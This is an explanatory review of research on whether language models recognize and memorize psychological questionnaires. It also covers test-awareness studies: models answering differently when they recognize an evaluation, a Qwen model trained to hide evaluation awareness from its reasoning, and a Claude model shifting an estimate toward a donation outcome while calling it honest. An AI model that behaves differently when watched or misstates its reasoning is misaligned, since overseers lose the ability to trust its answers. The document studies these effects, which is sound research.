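Choi and colleagues argue that if a model can tell from the text alone that an item measures Agreeableness, it may give the answer expected of an agreeable respondent. Its answers would then be consistent across the whole scale without reflecting any stable tendency. Memorizing the inventory would create the same problem, so how the model knows what an item measures may not matter much to a researcher who wants to measure its personality.

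Their rewritten items give this argument some support. They measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores depends on which trait the item belongs to. On the BFI-44, this share fell in all eight models, from an overall 49% with the original items to 24% with the rewritten ones. Random groupings of the items would give about 9%. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, and the change was not statistically significant. The rewritten items also describe much more specific situations, and people's answers to those might be less consistent too. Without human answers to the same items, it isn't clear how much of the change comes from hiding the trait.

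The researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both versions of each model had the same exposure to the questionnaires during pretraining. Tuning raised the share of variation explained by the target value from 42% to 61% on average for the original PVQ-40 items, but the share stayed at about 45% for the rewritten items. Instruction tuning therefore seems to affect answers most when the value is easy to recognize, although four pairs of models are too few to be sure, and there was no consistent effect on the BFI-44.

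The choice of remedy depends on whether models retrieve memorized answers or infer the trait from an item's wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to test paraphrases and parallel versions instead of reusing human items word for word. That would help if models were retrieving memorized answers. But a faithful paraphrase of "Is talkative" is still obviously about talking, so it would do little to stop a model from inferring the trait. People can also infer what an item measures, and scale developers have long used subtle items to make faking harder.

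## Naming the test or mentioning its scoring while answering

In experiments so far, researchers have mostly asked models directly what a set of items was or how to score it. A model may also mention the test unprompted, in its reply or reasoning trace, while filling in a questionnaire. Such remarks would be better evidence that recognition influences the answers. But few researchers have looked for them, and the main study that mentions them used far more clinical questionnaires than personality inventories.

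### Questionnaires after a therapy conversation

In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2026), Khadangi, Marxen and three colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated chatbots as psychotherapy clients. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in July 2026. The researchers told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist, then asked about its early years, relationships, failures and hopes, using a published list of questions for therapists to ask. They reassured it with remarks such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist".

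After this conversation, the models filled in 22 questionnaires. Most measure symptoms such as anxiety, depression or compulsions, and two measure personality in general. The researchers kept each model in the client role and asked it to answer honestly about its typical experience. They gave each questionnaire in two formats, one with a single item per turn and one with all the items in a single prompt.

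The models were ChatGPT (Instant, Standard and Extended Thinking modes), Grok 4 (Expert and Fast modes), and Gemini 3.0 Pro and Fast. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client, saying it had no feelings that the questionnaires could measure.

According to the study, ChatGPT and Grok often identified the test when they saw a whole questionnaire, and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. In the study's December version, Gemini did neither. In the July version, Gemini often identified the test too, but still reported severe symptoms. That changes the interpretation considerably, because it is evidence that recognizing a test doesn't by itself lead a model to give healthy answers.

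### What the scores show

The table compares the two formats on eight of the clinical scales. In each cell, the first number comes from the item-by-item format and the second from the whole questionnaire. Higher scores mean more symptoms or, on the AQ, more autistic traits.

| Scale and range | ChatGPT Extended | Grok Expert | Grok Fast | Gemini Pro | Gemini Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7, anxiety (0–21) | 12 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 7 → 7 | 15 → 19 | 7 → 16 |
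| PSWQ, worry (16–80) | 80 → 16 | 27 → 16 | 51 → 46 | 76 → 80 | 49 → 76 |
| HAI, health anxiety (0–54) | 18 → 0 | 13 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 9 → 43 | 8 → 38 |
| GDS, depression (0–30) | 11 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 24 → 24 | 4 → 4 |
| OCI-R, compulsions (0–72) | 24 → 0 | 19 → 0 | 6 → 13 | 65 → 53 | 28 → 36 |
| AQ, autistic traits (0–50) | 31 → 13 | 25 → 24 | 15 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 21 → 30 |
| DES-II, dissociation (0–100) | 23 → 0 | 0 → 32 | 0 → 18 | 88 → 54 | 12 → 39 |
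| TRSI, shame (0–72) | 3 → 1 | 47 → 1 | 1 → 12 | 72 → 66 | 1 → 49 |

ChatGPT with extended thinking fits the researchers' description well. Its score on the GAD-7 dropped from 12, which counts as moderate anxiety in a person, to 0. On the PSWQ, a worry questionnaire, its score dropped from the highest possible to the lowest. The study reports a single total score for each of 14 clinical questionnaires, and ChatGPT's fell on 13 of them.

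To score 16 on the PSWQ, ChatGPT had to rate the five reverse-scored items 5 and the other 11 items 1. Rating every item 1 would have given a score of 11 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 36. ChatGPT didn't need the scoring key to choose its ratings this way, since the direction of an item like "I never worry about anything" is obvious.

The two Grok modes differed sharply. Grok Expert's scores fell on 13 of the 14 scales, but its dissociation score rose from 0 to 32, just above the level researchers have used as a reference point for pathological dissociation in people. Grok Fast's scores rose on most of the scales, and its AQ score went from 15 to 40, well past the usual screening threshold of 32. The statement that Grok's answers clustered near the healthy end is therefore true of only one mode. The study also calls Grok's profile "comparatively stable", although Grok Expert's shame score fell from 47 to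 1.

Gemini's scores stayed high, as the researchers report, but they didn't all move in the same direction. Gemini Pro's score rose from 15 to 19 on the GAD-7 and from 9 to 43 on health anxiety, but its totals fell on nine of the 14 scales, while Gemini Fast's rose on nine. The researchers also describe high anxiety scores in "both Pro whole questionnaire conditions", but there was only one such condition. The other high score, 16 on the GAD-7, belongs to Gemini Fast.

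### Why the change of format proves little

The study reports that models "frequently" named a test, but it gives no counts for any model and doesn't identify which scores came from conversations where this happened. Grok Fast may have failed to recognize the tests, or it may have recognized them and reported more symptoms anyway. The researchers have released coded records of 525 later sessions, but the records don't include these questionnaires.

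Each cell in the results also gives a single score, without the number of runs or a margin of error. Some of the smaller changes, such as Gemini Pro's four points on the GAD-7, could easily be chance. ChatGPT's drop from 80 to 16 is much too large to attribute to chance, especially since nearly all of its other scores also fell.

Asking one item at a time did not keep the models from recognizing a test, either. Khadangi and colleagues asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, whereas Salecha and colleagues used a new session for each batch. When a model reached the last item of the GAD-7, it had already seen the other six.

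The formats also differ in how well they fit the role-play. A single question about worry could pass for another question from the therapist, so a model playing a troubled client might answer it in character. A page of numbered items looks more like paperwork, and the model may drop the character to fill it in. That would lower its scores even if it did not recognize the test.

The therapy role-play is unlikely to explain the whole effect in OpenAI's models, since O'Malley found a similar shift without a therapist. But neither study shows that recognition caused the shift.

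### The Big Five results

The published text doesn't show whether the Big Five answers changed with the format. Khadangi and colleagues give the results as a chart and a short description, without numbers, and the description doesn't compare the two formats. They report that all three model families scored high on openness and agreeableness and fairly low on neuroticism. Grok came out as more extraverted and conscientious, ChatGPT as introverted and less conscientious, and Gemini as introverted but conscientious.

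If the effect that Salecha and colleagues found in GPT-4 also occurs in these models, presenting the whole inventory should have lowered their neuroticism scores and raised their scores on the other four traits. The closest test of this is the Empathy Quotient, which isn't a symptom scale and on which a high score is flattering. When the models were given the whole questionnaire instead of single items, ChatGPT Extended's score rose from 32 to 61 out of 80 and Grok Expert's from 48 to 69, while Gemini Pro's fell from 32 to 26. ChatGPT's Standard mode had already scored 71 with single items and didn't score higher with the whole questionnaire. The contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore extend beyond symptoms, but one empathy scale can't show how the models would score on five personality traits.

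Gemini's low neuroticism score is odd, because worry is a central part of the trait and Gemini scored between 49 and 80 on the worry questionnaire, where the maximum is 80. A person with such scores would almost certainly be high in neuroticism. On the other personality test, 16Personalities, Gemini's type ended in T for "turbulent", a label for people who are self-conscious and easily stressed. Gemini may have treated the Big Five inventory as a different sort of task from the clinical forms. If so, the anxiety results may not carry over to personality inventories.

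### When every session named the test

The July revision includes a better-controlled experiment on the GAD-7. The researchers ran 100 conversations with five products: ChatGPT Instant, ChatGPT Thinking, Grok Expert, Grok Fast and Gemini Flash. Each conversation had 13 open questions and two unrelated tasks, followed by the seven GAD-7 items, one at a time. They then asked whether the model had recognized the last test and could name it.

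The only planned difference was the interviewer's manner, with 25 conversations in each of four styles:

| Style of interview | Average GAD-7 score | Conversations scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist who has the model restate each answer in a more balanced way | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral, structured interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who tells the model to say so if it would be misleading to claim feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

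The models correctly named the GAD-7 in all 100 conversations. One of them, in the last group, refused to rate any items but still identified the test. Salecha and colleagues' recognition test apparently didn't require models to name the exact questionnaire.

Models that could name the test therefore produced averages from 0 to 14, depending on how the interviewer spoke to them. This is evidence against a simple rule that models give healthy answers whenever they recognize a questionnaire. The zeros are not surprising, because one prompt practically invited the model to deny symptoms. The high scores are more informative, because they came from models that could identify the exact test.

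However, the researchers asked about recognition only after the last item. A model that identified the GAD-7 at that point may not have recognized it when rating the first item, whereas a model that receives the whole questionnaire can recognize it before giving any rating. The question also presupposed that there had been a test, and the study describes no control in which the last few questions did not come from a test. A better version of the study would name the GAD-7 before the first item in half of the warm conversations. If scores stayed near 13 in both halves, recognition would have little effect in that setting.

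The result also may not apply to personality inventories. The GAD-7 is short, and clinics and websites all use the same wording. Nobody seems to have asked a current model to name the Big Five Inventory after filling it in.

### Four kinds of remark in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace could show recognition earlier, while the model is still choosing its answer. But a trace can mention a questionnaire in several ways, and not all of them mean the model has seen the test before. The examples below are invented and refer to "Is reserved", item 6 of the BFI-44.

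| What the model does in its trace | Invented example | Explanation that needs no memory of the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Names an inventory | "These are from the Big Five Inventory." | The prompt named it, or the model guessed from the style |
| Notes a reverse-keyed item | "This one is reverse-scored." | Reserved people are less extraverted |
| Infers that it is being tested | "They may be checking my consistency." | Any long list of rating questions looks like a test |
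| Picks an answer for its score | "Disagreeing will make me seem more outgoing." | The flattering answer is easy to guess |

Naming the test and mentioning its scoring can occur separately. A model could name the inventory and then answer as honestly as it can, or choose the most sociable-sounding answer to every item without recognizing the inventory. When researchers ask a model for a particular score, as in Han and colleagues' target test, a trace that mentions scoring only reflects the model following instructions.

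Many researchers tell the model that it is taking a personality test, and some name the inventory. If the prompt names the inventory, a trace that repeats the name isn't evidence that the model recognized the items. Details that are missing from the prompt are much better evidence. For example, if a researcher shuffles the items and removes their numbers, and the model writes that "Is reserved" is item 6 and belongs with "Is talkative", the wording of the items can't explain the number.

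### How researchers grade traces

Researchers who study safety tests already distinguish between some of these remarks. They worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test, so they use a second model to search its traces for signs of this. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) gave their judge model two separate questions about each trace: whether the model infers that the question is test-like or comes from a set of test questions, and whether it infers that the user is trying to evaluate it.

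The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, answers yes or no to each question and must support every yes with exact quotations. One researcher checked its answers on 50 traces, agreeing on test-like questions in all 50 and on the user's purpose in 46. They had picked most of these traces because the judge had flagged them, so the check is better evidence about false alarms than about missed cases.

The two labels turn out to pick up quite different things. These are the rates for an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five of the study's 16 sets of prompts:

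| Prompts | Model says the question is test-like | Model says the user is evaluating it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 34.5% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common mistakes | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench, harmful requests with tricks to get around refusals | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat, real conversations between people and a chatbot | 7.5% | 9.5% |

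Qwen's reasoning mentioned a test's source in response to exam questions and the user's motives in response to suspicious requests. None of the 16 sets is a personality inventory, and it is unclear which pattern an inventory would produce. An inventory has the fixed format of an exam, but its questions about the respondent could also prompt reasoning about the user's motives.

Even in WildChat's real conversations, the judge found some kind of suspicion in a noticeable share of traces, although some of those users may have been testing the chatbot. A study of personality items would need a similar baseline, such as ordinary questions about preferences, before a rate of 10% could count as a sign of recognition.

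Donnelly and colleagues' judge is given the trace but not the prompt, so on a questionnaire it couldn't distinguish a model that recognized the Big Five Inventory from one that copied the name from its instructions. One set of their prompts asked Qwen to assess the safety of another AI's answer. Normal reasoning about that task could sound like awareness of being evaluated, so the researchers added examples to the judge's instructions to prevent the confusion. On a questionnaire, "I need to rate this personality statement" could mislead a judge in the same way.

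Neither label covers a model that picks an answer because of how it will be scored. A better starting point for that case is the method Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used in *Value Leakage* to find out whether models admit to bias. Their judge sorts traces into four groups: the model admits its answer is biased, mentions a possible bias without saying whether it applies, doesn't mention bias, or denies being biased.

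In one experiment, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. In one conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the model lowers its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly calling the estimate honest. A Qwen model in the same experiment wrote openly that it should aim for a number that would benefit the good cause.

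A model can therefore deny in its trace a bias that its answers show. Betley and colleagues detect the bias by comparing answers to two versions of the prompt that differ only in which side of the threshold helps the good cause. The same method could work for an inventory. Researchers could ask for honest answers in both versions, but say in one that high extraversion scores lead to the donation and in the other that low scores do. If the ratings shifted toward whichever scores led to the donation, the model would be choosing answers for their scores, whatever it wrote in the trace.

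### No counts for personality items

No one appears to have published a count of how often models name an inventory, notice reverse-keying or suspect they are being tested when they reason about personality items. Published excerpts of such reasoning are equally hard to find. The closest evidence is an observation by Khadangi and colleagues about whole questionnaires, for which they give no count.

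*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) examined reasoning about Big Five items, but for another purpose. The researchers gave models a person's answers to 20 of these items and had them predict the person's answers to other questionnaires. A second model read each reasoning trace and listed the Big Five items that the first had relied on. A similar judge model could look for remarks about the test itself, so the missing study would not be hard to do. It would work best with open-weight models, because researchers can read their full traces.

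### Why a silent trace doesn't show ignorance

A model that fills in the BFI-44 may have recognized the inventory even if its trace never mentions it. Recognition doesn't require any written steps, and a model that has to rate "Is talkative" from 1 to 5 has little reason to comment on the item's source. With many commercial models, researchers can read only a summary of the reasoning, which could omit a passing remark about the test. Betley and colleagues had to rely on such summaries for most of their models.

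A model can become better at identifying evaluations when asked, yet mention them less often unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures from the UK's AI Security Institute showing that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked after an interaction, identified 12.5% of evaluations, while its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The share of interactions in which Claude mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore have made the newer model seem much less aware of tests.

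Donnelly and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. On MMLU's exam questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, but the judge found remarks about a test-like question in only 17% of traces. When told in the instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model rarely used the sign, so it wasn't simply reacting to the multiple-choice format. The experiment shows that recognition can affect an answer without appearing in the trace, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

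Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues tested how well three families of methods that do this could predict the sign. The usual measure is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer with the sign above a randomly chosen answer without it, where guessing scores 50%. The best method had a median score of about 72% across four sets of prompts, and did no better than guessing on one of them.

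Reasoning before answering can also cause a model to recognize a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared versions of three models that reason before answering with versions that don't. Evaluation awareness was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in the reasoning versions, which picked up on clues such as an unusually structured request. A model that names the Big Five Inventory in its reasoning might therefore not have recognized it if it had answered at once.

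It is also unclear how much a remark in the trace affects the answer. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Neither study seems to have used personality inventories.

A count of spontaneous remarks is best treated as a minimum estimate of how often the model recognized the test. Asking the model right after the questionnaire whether it recognized the test will usually give a higher figure, but the question itself may prompt a recognition that played no part in the answers. Researchers could collect both figures from the same personality inventory sessions, and the share of sessions in which the model recognized the test while answering would probably lie between them.

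## Public-domain and proprietary inventories compared

No published study seems to have tested whether language models can reproduce items from the NEO PI-R or the MMPI, two of the best-known commercial inventories. It is reasonable to guess that models recognize and reproduce free inventories better, since anyone may copy an IPIP item, while publishers restrict copying of the other two. That guess is uncertain because people also copy restricted tests without permission and leave many free ones uncopied. The nearest evidence comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

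### How free items and keys spread

Researchers who study language models now put much of this material online themselves. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to the Big Five. Their appendix lists all fifty items of the IPIP questionnaire with each item's trait and scoring direction, so a model trained on that page would have seen the full test and its scoring key.

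They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer the questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, and released their data. If the files pair each answer with its item, every item appears in them 406 times.

Copies of an inventory often differ from the original. Frising and Balcells' table adds the "I" that IPIP leaves out, and it groups the items by trait, so a model could not learn the original item numbers from it.

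The appendix to *R.U.Psycho?* includes the whole BFI-44 without a scoring key, and item 20 has a typo, "as an active imagination" instead of "has an active imagination". Such errors could help researchers trace where a model learned an item, because a model that repeats the typo was probably trained on that copy or one made from it. The same appendix includes questions from the Beck Depression Inventory, a clinical questionnaire from 1961, with a score from 0 to 3 beside each answer, so it is hard to copy the test in that format without also copying its key.

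Papers from 2025 probably appeared too late to explain much of the results for GPT-5 and the other models in Han and colleagues' study. They matter more for later models, whose training data may include them.

### How a sold test can leak

Psychologists try to keep many tests away from people who may have to take them. According to the American Board of Professional Psychology's *Protecting test secure information*, examiners can't assume that results are reliable or valid if test takers have seen the materials beforehand.

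No one seems to have measured how many copies of the NEO PI-R or MMPI-2 are online despite being proprietary, but their items could get there in several ways. Articles print sample items with the publisher's permission, and a few items per article could add up to a large part of a test across many articles. People also scan old manuals, attach questionnaires to theses, and post questions they remember. Developers collect web text in bulk, so an unauthorized copy can enter the training data as easily as a licensed one.

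A scoring key can circulate without the items, as the HEXACO-100's list of reverse-keyed items does. This may be common for proprietary tests, since an article can list item numbers without reproducing the protected wording. With IPIP questionnaires, items and keys usually appear together. Researchers who compare the two kinds of test should therefore test models on items and keys separately.

Ownership may matter most by influencing which tests researchers choose. Free inventories are much more common than commercial ones in research on language models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists the MMPI-2 and two other commercial inventories as absent from this research and attributes this largely to copyright and licensing. However, *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) had already included the MMPI-2 in a set of tests for GPT-3.5.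 Each study that reprints a free inventory adds a copy for later models to learn, so any gap in exposure between free and commercial inventories has probably been growing.

### Free substitutes for the NEO PI-R

IPIP's substitute for the NEO PI-R makes it harder to tell what a model has learned about the original. The two are still the obvious pair for comparing a public-domain inventory with a proprietary one, since both measure the same 30 facets.

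The similar names are part of the problem. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the 300-item substitute the IPIP-NEO, while *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) calls it the IPIP-NEO-PI, which differs from the commercial name only by a prefix and a letter. A model asked for a NEO PI-R item may well reply with an IPIP item. That reply fails completely if researchers score exact wording, even though the model has recalled a real item from a closely related test. It may get partial credit if they score similarity of meaning, because Goldberg chose the item to measure the same facet. Neither score shows whether the model has seen the NEO PI-R. Researchers would need to compare each answer with the items of both inventories and record which inventory it matches.

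A model's knowledge of the NEO's scoring is equally ambiguous evidence that it was trained on the NEO itself. IPIP publishes keys that assign its own items to the NEO's facets, so a model can learn from free material what the facets are and what kind of statement belongs to each. It may then use that knowledge to sort the commercial items correctly.

IPIP questionnaires also share many sentences. Frising and Balcells tested whether they could make a model choose extraverted statements from a list of ten. They attribute five of the statements to the 50-item questionnaire and five to a longer inventory, for which they cite IPIP's key to the NEO domains, but six of the ten appear in the 50-item questionnaire they print. A sentence such as "I am the life of the party" can therefore reach the web through several questionnaires, and a model may recognize it readily even if its training data included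 few copies of the questionnaire being tested.

### Four inventories with similar terms

Han and colleagues found stronger signs of contamination for the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 than for the MFQ and SD-3. They suggested that the first two are more widely available online and more common in research on language models. To support this, they compared citation counts for a main paper on each inventory.

The comparison can't show whether ownership matters, because Han and colleagues describe all four inventories as free for noncommercial academic research. It is also weak evidence for the narrower claim that more exposure leads to more contamination. The table shows the citation counts alongside the two tests of item wording. Each baseline estimates what a model might score if it hadn't memorized the items.

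| Inventory | Citations | Similarity of recited items (baseline) | Hidden words found (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 12,560 | 0.36 (0.32) | 34% (16%) |
| PVQ-40 | 7,087 | 0.37 (0.41) | 57% (41%) |
| MFQ | 4,226 | 0.17 (0.30) | 35% (25%) |
| SD-3 | 3,369 | 0.24 (0.19) | 31% (18%) |

When models fill in hidden words, the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 have the largest margins over their baselines, at 18 and 16 percentage points, but the SD-3 is close behind at 13. When models recite items, the least-cited inventory has the largest margin, and the PVQ-40 falls below its baseline. The hidden-word baseline is only approximate because it comes from the weakest tenth of the 21 models, which may also have learned some items.

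The study ranks the inventories by raw scores, and these rankings also differ between measures. The BFI-44 and PVQ-40 take the top two places on only two of the five measures (similarity of recited items and hitting a target score). On the other three, either the MFQ or the SD-3 is in the top two. Even a random ranking of four inventories would have a one-in-six chance of putting the two most-cited ones first and second.

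The citation counts also don't measure how often the items appear in text. The BFI figure is for a 2007 paper on the ten-item short form, not the 44-item version that the researchers tested. The PVQ figure is for an overview of Schwartz's theory of values. Most papers that cite either work don't reprint any items. Counting copies of the items in a large collection of web text would be a better measure.

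The SD-3 may have been at a disadvantage for a different reason. Han and colleagues' version has 24 items, while *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* gives the number as 27. Unless the three missing items were the last three, some later items would have the wrong numbers, and the researchers would have marked correct answers to them as wrong.

At least one model, GPT-5, had learned some SD-3 items. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.70 to the real items, slightly higher than its 0.67 on the BFI-44. However, the SD-3 average comes from only 22 answers because GPT-5 refused most of the requests.

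### An adapted MMPI-2

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, gave models a version of the MMPI-2. They chose it partly because it has no direct questions about traits, so its purpose is "unclear to the interviewee". They hoped this would reduce the bias from answering in a desirable way.

The prompt describes a person and has the model complete a sentence about whether that person marked a statement true or false. The description combines a few everyday facts with a psychological tendency, such as obsessiveness or low self-esteem, at one of three strengths. The models saw one statement at a time, so they couldn't recognize the MMPI-2 from seeing its items together, although the prompt does mention a "test result".

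The paper describes no check of whether the models had already learned the MMPI-2 in training. Such a check would matter more here than for most inventories, because the MMPI-2 relies partly on hiding what its items measure, and this doesn't work on a model that has memorized the scoring key.

The scales in *MindShift* were probably not very subtle. Vasiliuk and colleagues left out the original clinical scales, which contain many of the items whose purpose is hard to guess. Instead they used 15 content scales, such as Anxiety, Anger and Family Problems, because these are easier to interpret. They also used three scales that check how honestly and carefully someone has answered.

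The results also suggest that models could tell what many of the statements were about. When the researchers added a strong tendency to a description, large Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models raised their scores on the matching scale 98% to 100% of the time. A model can do this from the meaning of the statements alone, so this is not evidence that the models had learned the MMPI-2 in training.

The study would be hard to turn into a test of recall because the researchers adapted the questionnaire for language models, and a model that had memorized the official items might not reproduce the adapted versions. Their example of an inventory statement, "I am the life of the party", is an IPIP item. They also planned to release their prompts. If these include the adapted statements, future models will have another way to learn something close to a commercial test.

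### Pictures from a projective test

There is some direct evidence that restricted test material has reached a model, though the material is pictures rather than inventory items. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), a person makes up a story about each of several ambiguous scenes, and a psychologist interprets the stories. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, wanted to use tests of this kind on language models and first checked whether models could already recognize the original pictures, using questions at three levels.

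| Level | Example question | Strong evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the picture | Is it from a famous psychology test? | The model names the TAT card or its author, Henry Murray |
| Giving the standard interpretation | What is happening in this scene? | The story closely follows the card's classic interpretation |
| Knowing the background | When did someone make the picture, and what does it assess? | The model gives facts that the picture doesn't show |

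Wang and colleagues report strong evidence at all three levels for one picture and one model, Google's Gemini. In the printed reply, Gemini correctly identifies the picture as Card 12F and describes common interpretations, including that it shows conflict between generations and that the older woman represents the younger one's future.

The card number is the best evidence because it is arbitrary, like an item number in a questionnaire, and nothing in the scene suggests it. The interpretations are much weaker evidence, since the picture shows a young woman with an older, hooded woman behind her, which might suggest aging to anyone. Gemini may also have learned about the card without seeing it, since articles describe TAT cards in words and a model could match a description of Card 12F to the picture.

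However, the printed reply also mentions GenPT, the researchers' new method. The session therefore probably contained some of their material, and Gemini could have learned from it that the picture came from the TAT and perhaps which card it was. One of their sample questions includes the test's name. Asking again in a session without that material would show whether Gemini recognizes the picture on its own. Ideally, the researchers would also have checked, as a control, whether Gemini gave card numbers for the 28 new TAT-style scenes they had already produced.

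Wang and colleagues conclude that current models that process images have most likely trained on the pictures from traditional projective tests. Their evidence comes from one card and one model, which is too little to support a claim that broad. Still, the result suggests that restricted material can leak, which would be enough reason not to assume that a model has never seen a commercial inventory.

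### What chatbots disclose about restricted tests

Neuropsychologists use performance validity tests to detect people who fake or exaggerate an impairment, for example to win compensation. These tests stop working if people know how to pass them. *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?* (Lavigne, Rios and Davis, 2024, *The Clinical Neuropsychologist*) examined how much chatbots would reveal about them.

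The researchers questioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard, now called Gemini, in 2023 and again in 2024. In one set of questions, they began with general topics and became more specific in response to the answers. In another, they asked directly how to fake or cheat. Raters judged whether each reply was inaccurate and, if it wasn't, how much of a threat it posed to the tests.

| Rating | 2023 | 2024 |
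|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 35–42% | 16–28% |
| Moderate or high threat | 24–41% | 17–31% |

Both shares fell, so the share of replies that were accurate but posed little or no threat must have grown. ChatGPT's replies became more accurate while the threat stayed about the same, and Bard's changed little on either measure. When asked how to fake an impairment, the chatbots raised ethical objections, which were stronger in 2024 than in 2023.

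These results show that both chatbots could give useful information about tests that psychologists try to keep secure, but not that they had memorized any test materials. A reply could help someone cheat just by explaining the general principle of a test, which textbooks and articles also explain. The study didn't include any freely available tests for comparison, and much newer models have replaced both chatbots.

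A chatbot's refusal to answer is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer. The chatbots became more opposed to helping people cheat over the same period in which their replies became more accurate, so a researcher who counted only successful disclosures could easily have mistaken growing reluctance for declining knowledge.

### Refusals in a comparison of owners

Refusals are likely to distort any direct comparison of free and commercial inventories. A model may have read many notices against copying the MMPI-2 and few against copying the IPIP. It could then refuse to recite the MMPI-2 but agree to recite the IPIP, even if it knew both equally well. Models also don't judge ownership reliably. In Han and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 90% of the requests for each of the four inventories, all of which researchers can use for free.

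Suppose a model can reproduce half of the items in each of two 120-item inventories, one public-domain and one proprietary. It refuses 10% of the requests for public-domain items and 80% of the requests for proprietary ones, regardless of whether it can reproduce the item. If researchers count refusals as failures, the model scores 45% on the public-domain inventory and 10% on the proprietary one. If they exclude refusals, it scores about 50% on both, which is correct.

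Leaving refusals out of the score is also misleading if the model answers only when it is sure of the wording, because its 24 answers on the proprietary inventory could all be right, for a score of 100%. Researchers should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and use a second test that gives models less reason to refuse.

### A fairer comparison

A multiple-choice test would avoid most of these problems. For each item, the model would see the original sentence and three paraphrases of similar length and clarity, and would choose the published version. The prompt wouldn't need item numbers, and because it wouldn't name the inventory or ask the model to reproduce any text, the model would have little reason to refuse.

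The NEO PI-R has eight items per facet, and its 300-item IPIP substitute has ten. Taking four items per facet from each inventory would give two 120-item sets matched in length and subject. Some IPIP items also appear in other free questionnaires, so researchers should mark these and report their results separately. Both sets should be in the same language, since a model may recognize or reproduce a questionnaire's items in English but not in translation.

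A model that guessed would get about 30 of the 120 items right, and would reach 40 only about one time in 40. Showing that a model does better on one inventory than the other requires a larger difference. If a model scored around 50% on both, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Even a score well above 25% would not prove that a model had seen the items, because published items may sound more natural than the paraphrases. Testing a model that had never seen either inventory would show how large this effect is. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) used a similar control for ordinary text. GPT-Neo, which was trained on a public dataset, the Pile, correctly completed 40% of the passages in one test. GPT-2, which is similar in size but had different training data, completed about 6%, presumably because that 6% was easy to predict.

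It is hard to be sure that any current model has never seen the IPIP. But some developers publish their training data, and researchers could search it for every item in both sets. They could then check whether models are more likely to recognize items with more copies in the data, and whether being proprietary makes any difference among items with the same number of copies.

Comparing the NEO PI-R with its public-domain substitute would not isolate the effect of ownership, because the two also differ in age and fame. Researchers would need several pairs, including at least one for the MMPI-2, which they might match with free symptom questionnaires.

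Researchers comparing the two kinds of inventory would need the publishers' permission to use the commercial items, and should run the models on their own computers. Sending the items to a company's chatbot could give its developer a copy of the test, and publishing them with the results would create the kind of leak the study was meant to measure.

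## Whether answers to reverse-keyed items reflect knowledge of the key

A model that knows how an inventory is scored may not use that knowledge when it answers about itself. Han and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every option of every BFI-44 item, and all three did so correctly. But a model filling in the questionnaire only has to rate how well each statement describes it, which it can do without using the key.

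One way to test whether a model uses the scoring key is to score an inventory's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. A model aiming for a high Extraversion score should agree with "Am the life of the party" and disagree with "Don't talk a lot", so both sets of items should give a high score. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared the two scores for 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. On average, the scores disagreed much more for the models than for people.

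### A measure of response bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a mixture of a trait, a response bias and random noise. The response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item is about. On a five-point scale, let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. A trait pushes F and R in opposite directions, while a bias pushes them the same way. The estimates are therefore

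bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2.

A model that answers 4 to every item has a bias of +1 and a trait score of 3. Its forward-keyed items alone would give a score of 4 and its reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 4 = 2, so the model would look extraverted on one half of the inventory and introverted on the other. The gap between the two scores is always twice the size of the bias.

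| Answers | Score from forward-keyed items | Score from reverse-keyed items | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
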